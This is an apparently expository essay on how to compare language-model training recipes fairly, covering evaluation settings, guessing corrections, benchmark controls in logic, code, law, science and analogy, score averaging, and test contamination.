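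Researchers can find a high enough token limit by raising it until scores stop changing. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 of 512 answers and made none wrong that had been right. In another, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 corrected none of 1,319 answers and made one wrong. Such a limit may suit only one model and task. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) finds no single reasoning allowance that works across models, partly because some models get stuck in loops and do better when the software forces them to answer. Published comparisons should also report how many tokens the models used. In *ReasonLab* (2026), models on a medium setting used only 7% to 20% of their allowance, so the setting is a poor measure of how much they reasoned.

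### The same settings or the best settings

Everyone agrees that two arms should face the same questions and the same marking. The dispute is over settings such as temperature, prompt and length limit. One side wants the same settings for every model. The other, which includes Hochlehnert and colleagues, wants the best settings for each. With m for a shared protocol and m_A and m_B for the best protocol for each arm, the two sides estimate

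θ(b, c, m) − θ(a, c, m) and θ(b, c, m_B) − θ(a, c, m_A)

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose an old and a new recipe have the following true accuracies at three temperatures.

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1.0 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 62 | 64 | 58 | 64 |
| New recipe | 56 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Lead of the new recipe | −6 | −1 | +8 | +2 |

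With shared settings, the new recipe can lose by 6 points or win by 8, depending on the temperature. This can happen without anyone cheating, because a team that develops its prompt and temperature while working on the new model will tend to choose settings that suit that model, then apply them to the baseline to be fair.

An AI agent needs a harness, the software that supplies tools and controls what the model sees. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, in a harness shared by all models, and 55.4% in Claude Code, the harness made by the model's developer. The shared harness makes scores comparable across models, but this model's score in it was well below what the model can do.

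Choosing the best settings for each arm avoids this problem but, as with training settings, favors the arm whose settings were searched more thoroughly. If temperature makes no difference to a model and a researcher tries 11 temperatures, averaging ten AIME runs at each, the best average will be about 2.5 points too high by chance. Choosing the temperature on separate questions and then running the real test once removes this bias.

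Equal effort is still hard to define, even when every model gets eleven trials. The trials take more compute for a model that writes longer answers, and a well-known baseline may come with settings that its developers have already tuned. A model that is sensitive to prompts also gains more from a search than one that works equally well with every prompt. That gain carries over to new questions, but it partly reflects how well the initial prompts suited the model.

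Actual protocols mix the two approaches. Hochlehnert and colleagues tuned the settings for each model and kept them fixed across tests, but they allowed the Qwen2.5-Math models only 4,096 tokens, because of those models' design, and the others 32,768. Their published temperature sweeps use three of the six tests on which they then ranked the models, so the final scores may partly reflect luck, though this should affect all the models similarly. OLMES keeps prompts fixed but accommodates weaker models, which often can't yet handle lettered options. It scores Llama2-7B on ARC-Challenge by answer text (54.2%) and Llama2-13B by letter (67.3%), so part of that gap may come from the format.

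The right comparison depends on the claim. A developer choosing a model for a product with a fixed prompt and a strict length limit should test every candidate under those conditions. To test whether a recipe improves reasoning, it is better to tune each model's settings with the same number of trials on separate questions, since a model may fail because of a bad prompt rather than weak reasoning. Also reporting scores over a range of shared settings takes little extra work and shows whether the winner depends on the settings chosen.

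### Comparable scores, different recipes

Evaluating models under one protocol makes their scores comparable, but not their training recipes. Hochlehnert and colleagues praise supervised fine-tuning, but the models they compared differ in more than training method. OpenThinker and s1.1 learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, whereas reinforcement learning had to improve on a model's own attempts. The nine 1.5-billion-parameter models also started from a model that had already learned from R1, so their reinforcement learning was applied after fine-tuning. The two groups also differ in model size and training data, and Eurus2 Prime, which is in the fine-tuned group, comes from a paper whose title is about reinforcement. The scores show that the fine-tuned models improved greatly, but they can't show that fine-tuning is the better method.

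When a gain survives re-evaluation, its cause may still be unclear. DeepScaleR scores higher than the model it started from, but it had more training, on more problems, and each of these could have contributed. A released model also usually comes from a single training run, so its score still includes training noise. Developers may publish only their best run, and re-evaluation would then confirm a score that the recipe rarely achieves.

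Re-evaluating Ma and colleagues' models could also show whether the code arm's lead depends on likelihood scoring, but the arms would still differ in other ways.

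## What the tests of logic, code, law, science and analogy measure

Even under a shared protocol, a model can score higher without reasoning better. It can gain points on a law exam by remembering statutes, on a science test by finding the answer in supplied text, and on any multiple-choice test by guessing. If code data raised a model's scores in all five domains that Ma and colleagues tested, the reason could be different in each domain.

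Guessing is the easiest of these influences to correct for. If a model reliably answers a share k of the questions correctly and picks at random among m options on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/m. A score of 40% then means k = 20% with four options and k = 36% with sixteen. With two options, 40% is below the 50% expected from guessing alone. Correcting for the other influences requires extra experiments, which differ by domain.

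### Logic

C-Eval contains 231 logic questions with four options each, so guessing would score about 25%. In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested models on these questions without giving them worked examples. GPT-4 scored 62.3% and GLM-130B scored 34.3%, though GLM-130B has fifty times as many parameters as Ma and colleagues' smaller models. On a test this hard, small models' scores would differ mostly by luck.

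Two years later, *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduced LogiEval, a larger collection of exam questions from the Chinese civil service exam, the American law and business school admission tests, and several aptitude tests. Its 6,174 test problems have between two and six options, most often three, so guessing would score about 29%. Seven reasoning models from early 2025 scored between 79% and 81%.

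The scores behind those totals vary widely by kind of question. Every model scored about 95% or more on "essential part" questions, which depend largely on knowing what a word means, but scores on syllogisms ranged from 52% to 73%. Guessing among five options would give 20%, though Liu and colleagues call the lowest syllogism scores near-random. In more than half of the problems, the task is to decide whether a statement follows from a passage, so the total mostly reflects that skill. DeepSeek-R1 leads xAI's Grok 3 by 1.8 points in the published totals, but if each of the ten formats counts equally, Grok 3 leads by 0.3 points.

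Many older logic tests no longer separate the best models. *HyperLogic* (2026), from Fudan University and Tencent, reports that three strong models scored between 97% and 100% on TruthQuest, SATBench and ZebraLogic. Some tests also have wrong answers in their answer keys. The paper cites an audit that found errors in 42.5% of the translations into formal logic in FOLIO, a widely used set of logic problems. Correcting the answers moved measured accuracy by 11 to 23 points, more than most changes in training data do.

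HyperLogic has 195 long scenarios in Chinese, with an average of 4.7 sub-questions each. To make the answer key reliable, two AI agents separately translated each scenario into a form that a logic solver can process, and a human expert settled the differences. A model earns credit for a scenario only if it answers every sub-question correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 92.6% of the sub-questions right but only 77.6% of the scenarios.

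This strict rule also changes some rankings. GLM-5.3 beat Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro by 1 point on whole scenarios but trailed it by 6 points on sub-questions. This is probably because GLM-5.3 ran out of space without giving a readable answer in 99 of its 585 runs, so it lost every sub-question in those scenarios. A researcher who saw only one of the two scores could easily mistake the effect of these missing answers for a difference in logic.

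A harder version has 100 scenarios with too many possibilities to work through without tools. No model exceeded 16% when answering directly, but letting the models write and run code added between 17 and 40 points. Scores with code measure programming as well as logic, so a training recipe with more code might raise them without improving deduction. Testing models from both recipes with and without code would help separate the two skills.

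A model can also score points by recalling facts instead of reasoning. For example, it can recall that penguins can't fly without working it out from a rule about birds and a list of exceptions. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) prevents this by using invented words such as "Kitylu". The model is given some general rules, then new facts one at a time, and after each fact it must answer whether a claim still holds (yes, no or unknown). A program generates the problems and works out the correct answers.

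Most models often kept their earlier answer when new evidence contradicted it. When the evidence should have turned a "yes" into a "no", OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered correctly only 3.5% of the time, compared with about 97% when the evidence supported its earlier "yes". Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but a model that repeated its last answer without weighing the evidence would produce the same pattern. GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4% of the contrary facts as weakening the claim, but judged the claim itself correctly in only 20.3% of those cases.

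The order of the questions also affected scores. Google's Gemma-4-31B identified 97% of weakening facts when asked first whether the claim held, and 26% when asked to identify the facts first. Letting Qwen3-32B reason at length before answering cut the gap between its scores on supporting and contrary evidence from 67 points to 1. Both changes are larger than most published effects of training data, so a comparison of recipes should keep the question order and reasoning setting fixed or test several of each.

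### Code

A typical programming question asks for a function that counts the distinct states in a matrix. Ma and colleagues scored the answers with BLEU, which compares the text of a program with a reference. A very small example shows why this is a poor measure. Suppose the reference is

def add(a, b): return a + b

and one model writes the same line with a minus sign, while another writes def add(x, y): return x + y. The first program is wrong and the second is right. BLEU splits each line into 12 symbols and counts the runs of one to four symbols that also occur in the reference. The wrong program matches 11 of 12 single symbols, 9 of 11 pairs, 8 of 10 triples and 7 of 9 runs of four. The geometric mean of these shares gives a BLEU score of 83. The correct program shares no run of four symbols with the reference, so its score is 0.

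Scoring by matching text can also mark correct answers wrong outside programming. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) tested the official exact-match scorer for the DROP reading benchmark on correct answers rewritten in another valid form, such as a different date format or spelling. The scorer accepted all the original answers but only a third of the rewritten ones. A training recipe could therefore change a model's score just by changing how the model writes dates.

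Unit tests avoid this by running the program on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. Names and layout no longer matter, except that the prompt must specify the function name that the tests will call. Because the model may write a different program each time, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. If c of n tries passed, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

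where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 3 successes in 10 tries, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 92%. The second figure suits a developer who can test five programs and keep one that works, but it says little about how often a single program will work.

Wrong programs can pass unit tests that leave out awkward inputs, such as an empty list or a negative number. EvalPlus, which Jiawei Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives HumanEval about 80 times as many tests. The extra tests lowered pass rates by as much as 19% to 29%, depending on the number of attempts allowed per problem, and changed the order of some models.

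LiveCodeBench (Jain et al., 2024) continually collects new programming contest problems and records their dates, so evaluators can choose problems newer than a model's training data. It also includes tasks that require predicting a given program's output. These are useful for studying reasoning because a model can't solve them just by reproducing a familiar solution. If a recipe improves code writing but not output prediction, it more likely taught the model common patterns than how to follow a program's logic.

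### Law

Ma and colleagues' law questions come from *JEC-QA* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2019), a collection of 26,365 questions from China's National Judicial Examination and from practice exercises. In one, Alice owes Bob 3,000 yuan and pays him with 10,000 yuan in counterfeit notes, which he knowingly accepts. The correct answer is that she has sold counterfeit money, not that she has used it. About half of the questions have one correct option out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The rest may have several correct options, so there are 15 possible answers and guessing scores 7%. Ma and colleagues' method picks a single option, so it suits only the questions with one correct option. Both of their pretrained arms of the same size scored within 4 percentage points of the 25% expected from guessing.

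Zhong and colleagues also divided the questions into knowledge questions, such as which things count as property in civil law, and case questions like the one about Alice. In a labelled sample, 66% of knowledge questions and 24% of case questions could be answered at least partly by matching words to a passage. Several linked steps of reasoning were needed for 8% of knowledge questions and 66% of case questions. A study of reasoning should therefore report the two kinds separately. If a recipe improves only the knowledge questions, the most likely explanation is that its training data contained more law.

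Another way to separate knowledge from reasoning is to supply the law in the prompt. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes how LegalBench, an American collection, does this in some of its tasks. In a rule-recall task, the model has to state a rule, such as the one for hearsay in federal courts. In a rule-conclusion task, the prompt contains the rule and a set of facts, and the model has to give the legal outcome.

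The same approach works with essays. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), experts marked essays that models wrote with and without the relevant statutes. With worked examples in both prompts, adding the statutes raised the score of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from 30.4 to 37.1 out of 100, but that of OpenAI's o3 only from 29.4 to 30.5. Not having the statutes was therefore not the main obstacle for o3, though both models are now old and each setting has only 21 essays. *CLaw* (2025) also suggests that knowing the statutes is not enough, in this case for Chinese law. Models that remembered statutes well generally analysed cases better, but Doubao-1.5-Pro, despite strong recall, was worse at finding the relevant articles for a case than some models that remembered less.

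*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,841 essay questions and 4,696 multiple-choice questions from 340 University of Zurich exams. On questions with 16 options, where guessing scores 6%, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got about 52%. Fan and colleagues also tested seven earlier models on 385 questions with 4, 8, 16 or 32 options. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of options grew, which they take as a warning about guessing and reliance on misleading cues.

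The drop has a simpler explanation. Each of these questions lists five legal statements, and each option is a possible set of true statements. There are 32 such sets, and the shorter versions of the questions contain the correct one plus a random selection of wrong ones. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly 81% of the time, independently of the others, and picks the option closest to its judgments. The third column gives the score predicted under these assumptions.

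| Options | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Predicted | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68.6 | 71 | 25.0 |
| 8 | 51.6 | 56 | 12.5 |
| 16 | 45.2 | 43 | 6.3 |
| 32 | 35.6 | 35 | 3.1 |

The calculation fits closely, although it assumes the same knowledge of the law in every row. With four options, the model can misjudge one or two statements and still find the right answer, because the correct option is often still the closest to its judgments. With 32 options, it has to judge all five statements correctly. A small improvement in judging statements will therefore look larger in one format than in the other. If accuracy per statement rose from 81% to 84%, for example, the 32-option score would rise from 35% to 42%.

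Exams may also be a poor guide to legal work. *LegalScope* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models and model settings on 861 exam questions and 276 prompts based on real Chinese judgments. Each legal issue appears twice, once with instructions to support the court's decision and once to oppose it, so remembering the outcome doesn't help much. Average exam and case scores had a correlation of 0.82, which falls to 0.72 without Llama 3.1 8B, a model that scored far below the others on both.

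The case scores are less certain than the exam scores because they depend on a language model's marking. The automatic marks correlated at 0.91 with a lawyer's marks on exam answers, but at only 0.31 on case analyses. The marker, GPT-5.5, gave its own high-effort setting the best case score, 92.8, while two lawyers gave the same setting 77.9, which ranks ninth. Han and colleagues hid the names of the models but acknowledge that a marker may still score its own style higher. The lawyers marked only ten case prompts per model, so their ranking is uncertain too. A recipe comparison scored this way would need human marks on a sample of answers from each recipe, to check that the marker isn't giving higher marks to one recipe's style.

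### Science

ScienceQA, which Lu and colleagues published in 2022, has about 21,000 questions from school science and related subjects. Nearly half come with a picture, and most come with a short lecture. One question shows a baby opening a cabinet and asks whether the force from the baby's hand is a push or a pull. Its lecture defines a push as a force away from the person and a pull as a force towards them. The number of options varies, and random guessing scores about 40%, so Ma and colleagues' scores of about 46% are only about six points above chance.

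Ma and colleagues put the lecture at the start of the prompt. Much of the task is then matching a definition to an example, which is mostly reading comprehension. The models also took only text as input, so they couldn't see the baby or the cabinet.

The lecture and the picture could both serve as controls. If an advantage disappears when the lecture is left out, the higher-scoring arm was probably better at using the lecture. Neither arm should have an advantage on questions that can't be answered without the picture. If the code arm led on these by as much as on the others, its lead would come from better guessing or a preference for certain kinds of answer, rather than from reasoning about the question.

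Later tests are much harder. GPQA (Rein and colleagues, 2023) has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who have doctorates or are working towards them. In a typical question, the test-taker must identify the product of a series of chemical reactions. Specialists scored 65%. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, despite having half an hour or more per question and full web access. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored about 92% on the hardest 198 questions, so this test too leaves little room to measure further improvement.

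The gap between the two groups of people is evidence that the questions can't simply be looked up, but it doesn't show how much of the specialists' advantage comes from reasoning and how much from facts learned over years. One control would be to give the models the necessary facts, as LegalBench supplies rules, and measure how much of the difference between two models remains. Humanity's Last Exam (Phan and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to 2,500 expert questions in many subjects. Most aren't multiple-choice, which nearly removes guessing, but obscure questions are hard to check. *HyperLogic* mentions reports of errors in this exam's answers as well.

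### Analogy

On E-KAR's analogy questions, Ma and colleagues put the original terms and each option into a template and chose the option with the lowest perplexity. That rule favours options whose words are common or often appear together, even when the relationship doesn't match. Measuring each option's perplexity without the original terms is a good control. If a model still picks the same option, it isn't using the analogy. E-KAR also requires background knowledge. For example, matching speed, time and distance with interest rate, principal and interest requires knowing how interest works.

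Letter puzzles need less knowledge of the world. In one, a b c changes to a b d, and the solver has to change i j k in the same way. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) that GPT-3 did as well as or better than university students on puzzles like this, on patterns of digits and on several other kinds of analogy. They concluded that analogical reasoning had emerged from training on text.

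Lewis and Mitchell objected in 2024 that the model might only have learned patterns involving the ordinary alphabet, which is very common in text. They made up new alphabets. If one begins h q d m, for example, h q d should change to h q m, by the same rule as before. People did about as well with these alphabets as with the normal one, while the GPT models did clearly worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models' ability was less general than people's.

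Webb and colleagues replied that the new alphabets also test counting. To find the letter after d, a model has to locate d in an unfamiliar list and move one place along, and language models of that time were bad at counting positions. A version of GPT-4 that could run code to do the counting solved the puzzles about as well as people did. On this view, the models could work out the analogy but made counting mistakes when applying it.

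The reply convincingly explains many of the errors, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Code helps the model count reliably, but the model still has to work out which rule to apply, so its success does suggest that it found the rule. However, people managed without such help, and a skill that fails whenever the alphabet changes is of limited use. The dispute is particularly relevant to studies of code data, because training on programs might improve the handling of positions in a list, which would raise scores on these puzzles without improving analogy. Asking the model to state the rule in words, and marking that separately from the final letters, would show whether it had improved at analogy or only at handling positions.

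These experiments used models that are now several generations old. The reasoning models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2025 scored between 83% and 91% on LogiEval's analogy questions. Their scores varied much more, from 55% to 92%, on questions about artificial languages, which require inferring the meaning of invented words from examples.

### Changing the question without changing the problem

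Some controls work in every domain. The easiest is to show the model only the answer options, without the question. A model that still does well must either have memorized the test or be using clues in the options, such as one being longer or more carefully worded than the rest.

Shuffling the answer options shows whether a model favors a particular position. A model that chooses A whenever it is unsure will do well on a test where A is often correct. Rewording the question, or changing its names and numbers, shows whether the model relies on familiar wording. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models on Discipline Knowledge Acquisition* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applied all three controls to M3KE, a set of 20,477 Chinese exam questions with four options each. The table gives the accuracy of four small models on the social science questions.

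| Model | Original | Question hidden | Options shuffled | Question reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 61.2 | 30.5 | 56.9 | 42.4 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 59.9 | 27.8 | 54.1 | 33.5 |
| InternLM-7B | 58.6 | 29.4 | 54.6 | 43.9 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 57.2 | 28.4 | 55.9 | 39.7 |

Without the question, all four models fell close to the 25% expected from guessing, so clues in the options contributed little. Shuffling lowered scores by 1 to 6 points. Rewording lowered them by 15 to 26 points and moved Baichuan2-7B from second place to last, more than 6 points behind the next model.

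The large effect of rewording could mean that the models relied on familiar phrases or that the new questions were worse. GPT-4 rewrote the questions, and changing one legal or economic term can easily make the stated answer wrong. Such damage can be common even when people take care. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote groups of closely related questions, audited 251 of the groups and discarded 115 for problems such as ambiguity, a wrong answer in the key or a version that had changed the task. Rewording is a better control if people also answer a sample of the new versions. If their accuracy falls too, the fault is probably in the rewriting.

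When comparing two recipes, the difference between the two arms' drops matters more than the size of each drop. If both arms lose 15 points when the questions are reworded, the original lead is unchanged. If the code arm leads by 5 points on the original questions but only ties on the reworded ones, its advantage depended on the wording.

### Requiring the right answer every time

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, measures how reliably models solve easy problems. It has 136 families of four related questions. Within each family, the questions differ in details such as names, layout or the order of clauses. The tasks include counting mugs in a picture, sorting a list and following an instruction to avoid certain words. Eighteen models each tried every question six times.

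Besides accuracy on a single try, they report the chance that several tries all succeed, written pass^k. If c of n tries were correct, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

If a model answers a question correctly in 5 of 6 attempts, its pass@1 is 83% and its pass@4 is 100%, but its pass^4 is only 33%. Multiplying the pass^4 values of the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct. The table shows the five best models.

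| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | Sixteen tries across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |

The average in the last column is 86%, compared with 96% to 98% on a single try. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure what a model can do at its best and hide how often it fails at simple things. The lower figure is often more relevant to someone who wants to automate a task.

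But much of the drop occurs simply because a model must get all four questions in a family right. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question, and is wrong on a random 4% of questions, would get all four right in only 0.96⁴ = 85% of families. The top models' results look much like this, since most of the drop in the table comes from adding more questions, not from repeating one. On average over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

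The failures also seem to depend on details of the individual question. Failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the others, and different models often failed the same one. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and that version accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers. A benchmark that included only that version would make the models look much worse than one that included any of the other three instead.

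A question entered the set only if at least one of five models got it wrong during development, and the related versions had to pass a similar test, so the figures don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. Individual human testers, working without calculators or other aids, were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions in the final set. Kelly and colleagues didn't test people on whole families or repeated tries, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

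The exam also provides little evidence about the five domains. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers, and only 2 of the 136 families test logical deduction. The team wrote analogy questions, but none of those families passed the checks. The text-only mistakes are more relevant. In 8% of all wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise and missed the detail that had changed. In 42 of 132 failures on simple text procedures, mostly by small models, the model worked out the correct result but gave a different answer.

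Requiring consistency can distinguish two models more clearly. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on families. Some of that increase is a change of scale, because the margins of error also grow, but the gap still rises from about 4 standard errors to between 6 and 7, treating the two models' scores as independent. Refusals to answer account for 4.4 points of the larger gap, which is another reason to check why answers fail before attributing the difference to reasoning.

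### From five domains to "general reasoning"

Ma and colleagues use the term "general reasoning" for the skill their logic, law, science and analogy tests measure. The term would be easier to justify if scores in different domains rose and fell together, as they often do across many models. In Kelly and colleagues' results for 18 models, scores in four areas (mathematics and algorithms, reasoning and language, spatial tasks, and vision) have correlations between 0.77 and 0.98. A single common factor, such as overall capability, could account for about 90% of the variation. But in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues found that three factors fitted their data from 29 models and 27 tasks better than one. They named the factors reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

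The common factor is harder to see among models of similar strength. For the nine best models in Kelly and colleagues' table, the correlation between mathematics and reasoning drops from 0.77 to 0.27, partly because there are only 18 families of reasoning questions. Among the seven models Liu and colleagues tested, those better at deduction tended to be worse at abduction (inferring the most likely explanation). The correlation is −0.58, but with seven models it could easily be due to chance.

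Even a strong common factor would not show that code improves reasoning in general, because models differ in size, data and later training, and better-funded models tend to be better at everything. Controlled experiments are better evidence. When Petty and colleagues varied the share of code, more code improved arithmetic but worsened general knowledge.

An average can hide such opposite effects. The average gain over D domains is

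(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_D)/D

which is close to zero both when nothing changes and when large gains and losses cancel out. Adding code during Ma and colleagues' instruction tuning changed the small text model's scores by +4.5 points on logic, +0.9 on law, −1.0 on science and −1.8 on analogy. The average is +0.7. But the logic gain appears to be a single question, and without it the average of the other three is −0.6. One answer therefore decides whether code seems to help or hurt.

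This happens because an unweighted average gives every domain the same weight, however small its test. With 22 logic questions and 1,000 law questions, each logic question counts about 45 times as much as a law question. The average also inherits the noise of the smallest test. If the domains' errors are independent, its standard error is

√(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE_D²)/D

An unpaired comparison on 22 questions has a standard error of nearly 15 points. Because of this, a four-domain average would still have a standard error of 3.7 points even if the other three tests were perfectly precise. Counting every question equally would reduce the noise, but the law questions would mostly determine the result. Researchers can choose weights to match a model's intended use, as long as they do so before seeing the scores.

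Differences in chance scores also complicate the average. A rise from 50% to 60% on a two-option test covers 20% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score, while a rise from 25% to 35% on a four-option test covers 13%. Subtracting the chance score and dividing by the distance from chance to a perfect score puts both tests on the same scale, though it doesn't make their questions equally hard.

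Gains in five domains count for less than five independent confirmations, because Ma and colleagues' scores in each column come from one trained model, and a lucky training run could have raised several of them together. Five of the six tests also use perplexity to choose between options, so a recipe that made the model better suited to that format could raise all five scores without improving reasoning. The evidence for a general effect would be much stronger if gains also appeared in written answers, in versions of the tests that supply the necessary knowledge, and in a domain that nobody had used to develop the recipe.

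## Prior exposure: when the training data resembles the test

A training recipe can also raise a score by preparing the model for a particular test. Giving both arms the same amount of data doesn't prevent this, because adding a few hundred test questions or changing the style of the exercises barely changes the total amount.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, is the most familiar example. If a share s of the questions is contaminated for one arm, and this raises its accuracy on them from p to q, its score rises by s(q − p). With 10% of the questions contaminated and accuracy on them rising from 60% to 90%, the arm gains 3 points, which equals B's lead over A in the running example. Arms with more code may be particularly exposed, because some GitHub repositories store benchmark problems with their official solutions, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues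 note in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). Replacing web text with the same number of tokens of GitHub code may therefore add test questions to one arm only.

A model can train on the test task without training on any of the test questions. It might practise on thousands of lettered multiple-choice questions from other exams, or on the training sets of CosQA and MBPP, as Ma and colleagues' tuned models did. A recipe that uses some of its tokens for such exercises will probably score higher than one that uses the same tokens for novels, whatever else the two recipes contain.

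Choosing a training mixture by its benchmark score can inflate that score even when the training data does not resemble the test. As with repeated tuning, if a team compares many equally good mixtures of text and code, the one that scores highest will lead by chance, and its lead will on average disappear when the team retrains on that mixture and tests on new questions. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated use of the same held-out questions as one way a test can leak into a model. Developers can also select the data directly for its similarity to the test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that compares pretraining documents with benchmark examples, including their answers. Two sets of documents chosen in different ways could have the same number of tokens but very different exposure to the test.

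### Giving every model the same preparation

To measure the effect of task training, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 released base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining at about that time. They estimated the computation C used to train each model and fitted

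A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

where A is accuracy, r is the score expected from guessing, c marks the point at which models start to beat guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The quantity of interest is θ, the newer models' lead at equal computation. It was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

They then gave all the models the same extra training and tested them again. The training used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on both tests, and neither remaining gap was statistically significant. Older models gained far more than newer ones, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

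As a check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to create the same gap artificially. They trained some of the older models on the task data and compared them with untouched copies. The trained copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After both groups went through a further round of training, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

They also changed the format of some tests. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models led older ones by only 0.1 and 1.2 points when scored on the likelihood of the answer texts, but by 12.0 and 11.4 points when the same questions had lettered options. On MMLU, switching from letters to answer texts cut the lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. The newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions, not more knowledgeable. This is also evidence against contamination as the main cause, but it isn't conclusive, because a model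 that had memorized questions together with their answer letters would also do better only in the lettered format.

| Test | Newer models' lead | Remaining gap after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The organizers of a public leaderboard had chosen GPQA and MuSR as tests that models were unlikely to have seen. The newer models still led on both, but equal practice removed the lead. On MMLU Pro and the hardest MATH problems, much of the lead remained after equal practice. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, practice reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant.

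The same adjustment changed a comparison closer to a test of data recipes. Models trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mostly on English by about 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, but after equal practice the gaps were about 1 point. Without the adjustment, the lead could easily have been credited to bilingual data.

The newer models may still be better, even though the gap is only half a point. In a related analysis in an appendix, their estimated lead after practice was −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The GSM8K result is compatible with a real advantage of up to about 6 points in school mathematics.

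### Practice as a real gain

Developers can reasonably object that a model that has practised mathematics problems is better at mathematics. If users want help with such problems, the practice improved the product, and adjusting for it removes a real advantage. This objection applies especially to the GSM8K result, because solving 600,000 problems could have taught the older models some mathematics as well as the format, and equal scores afterwards don't show how much of each they learned.

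Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues agree that the practice is legitimate. They compare it to training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which helped some runners. The organizers didn't ban it afterwards, and athletes everywhere took it up. Likewise, they propose letting every model prepare before comparing the results. They add that people usually adapt base models before using them, so scores after adaptation are often more relevant.

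A developer who will release one of two models unchanged can compare them as they are. But someone who claims that training on code improves reasoning has to rule out that the code data contained more exercises like the test. If it did, a few such exercises could raise the text-trained model to the same score. A good check is to give both models the same practice on these exercises before testing them, provided they get enough that further practice would make little difference.

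### Finishing questions from memory

The dispute over Alibaba's Qwen models shows how prior exposure can distort a comparison of training methods. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and checked whether the models, using greedy decoding, reproduced the rest word for word. The table gives the percentage of problems completed exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
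|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Mathematical skill alone would not let a model solve that many problems without seeing the whole question, so this is strong evidence that Qwen's training data included many of them. The drop to zero on the two 2025 tests fits this explanation.

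Completion results depend on how much of the problem the model is given. Given 80% of the text, Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems, which postdate its training. Competition problems often end in stock phrases, so a model can match a few endings exactly without having seen the problems.

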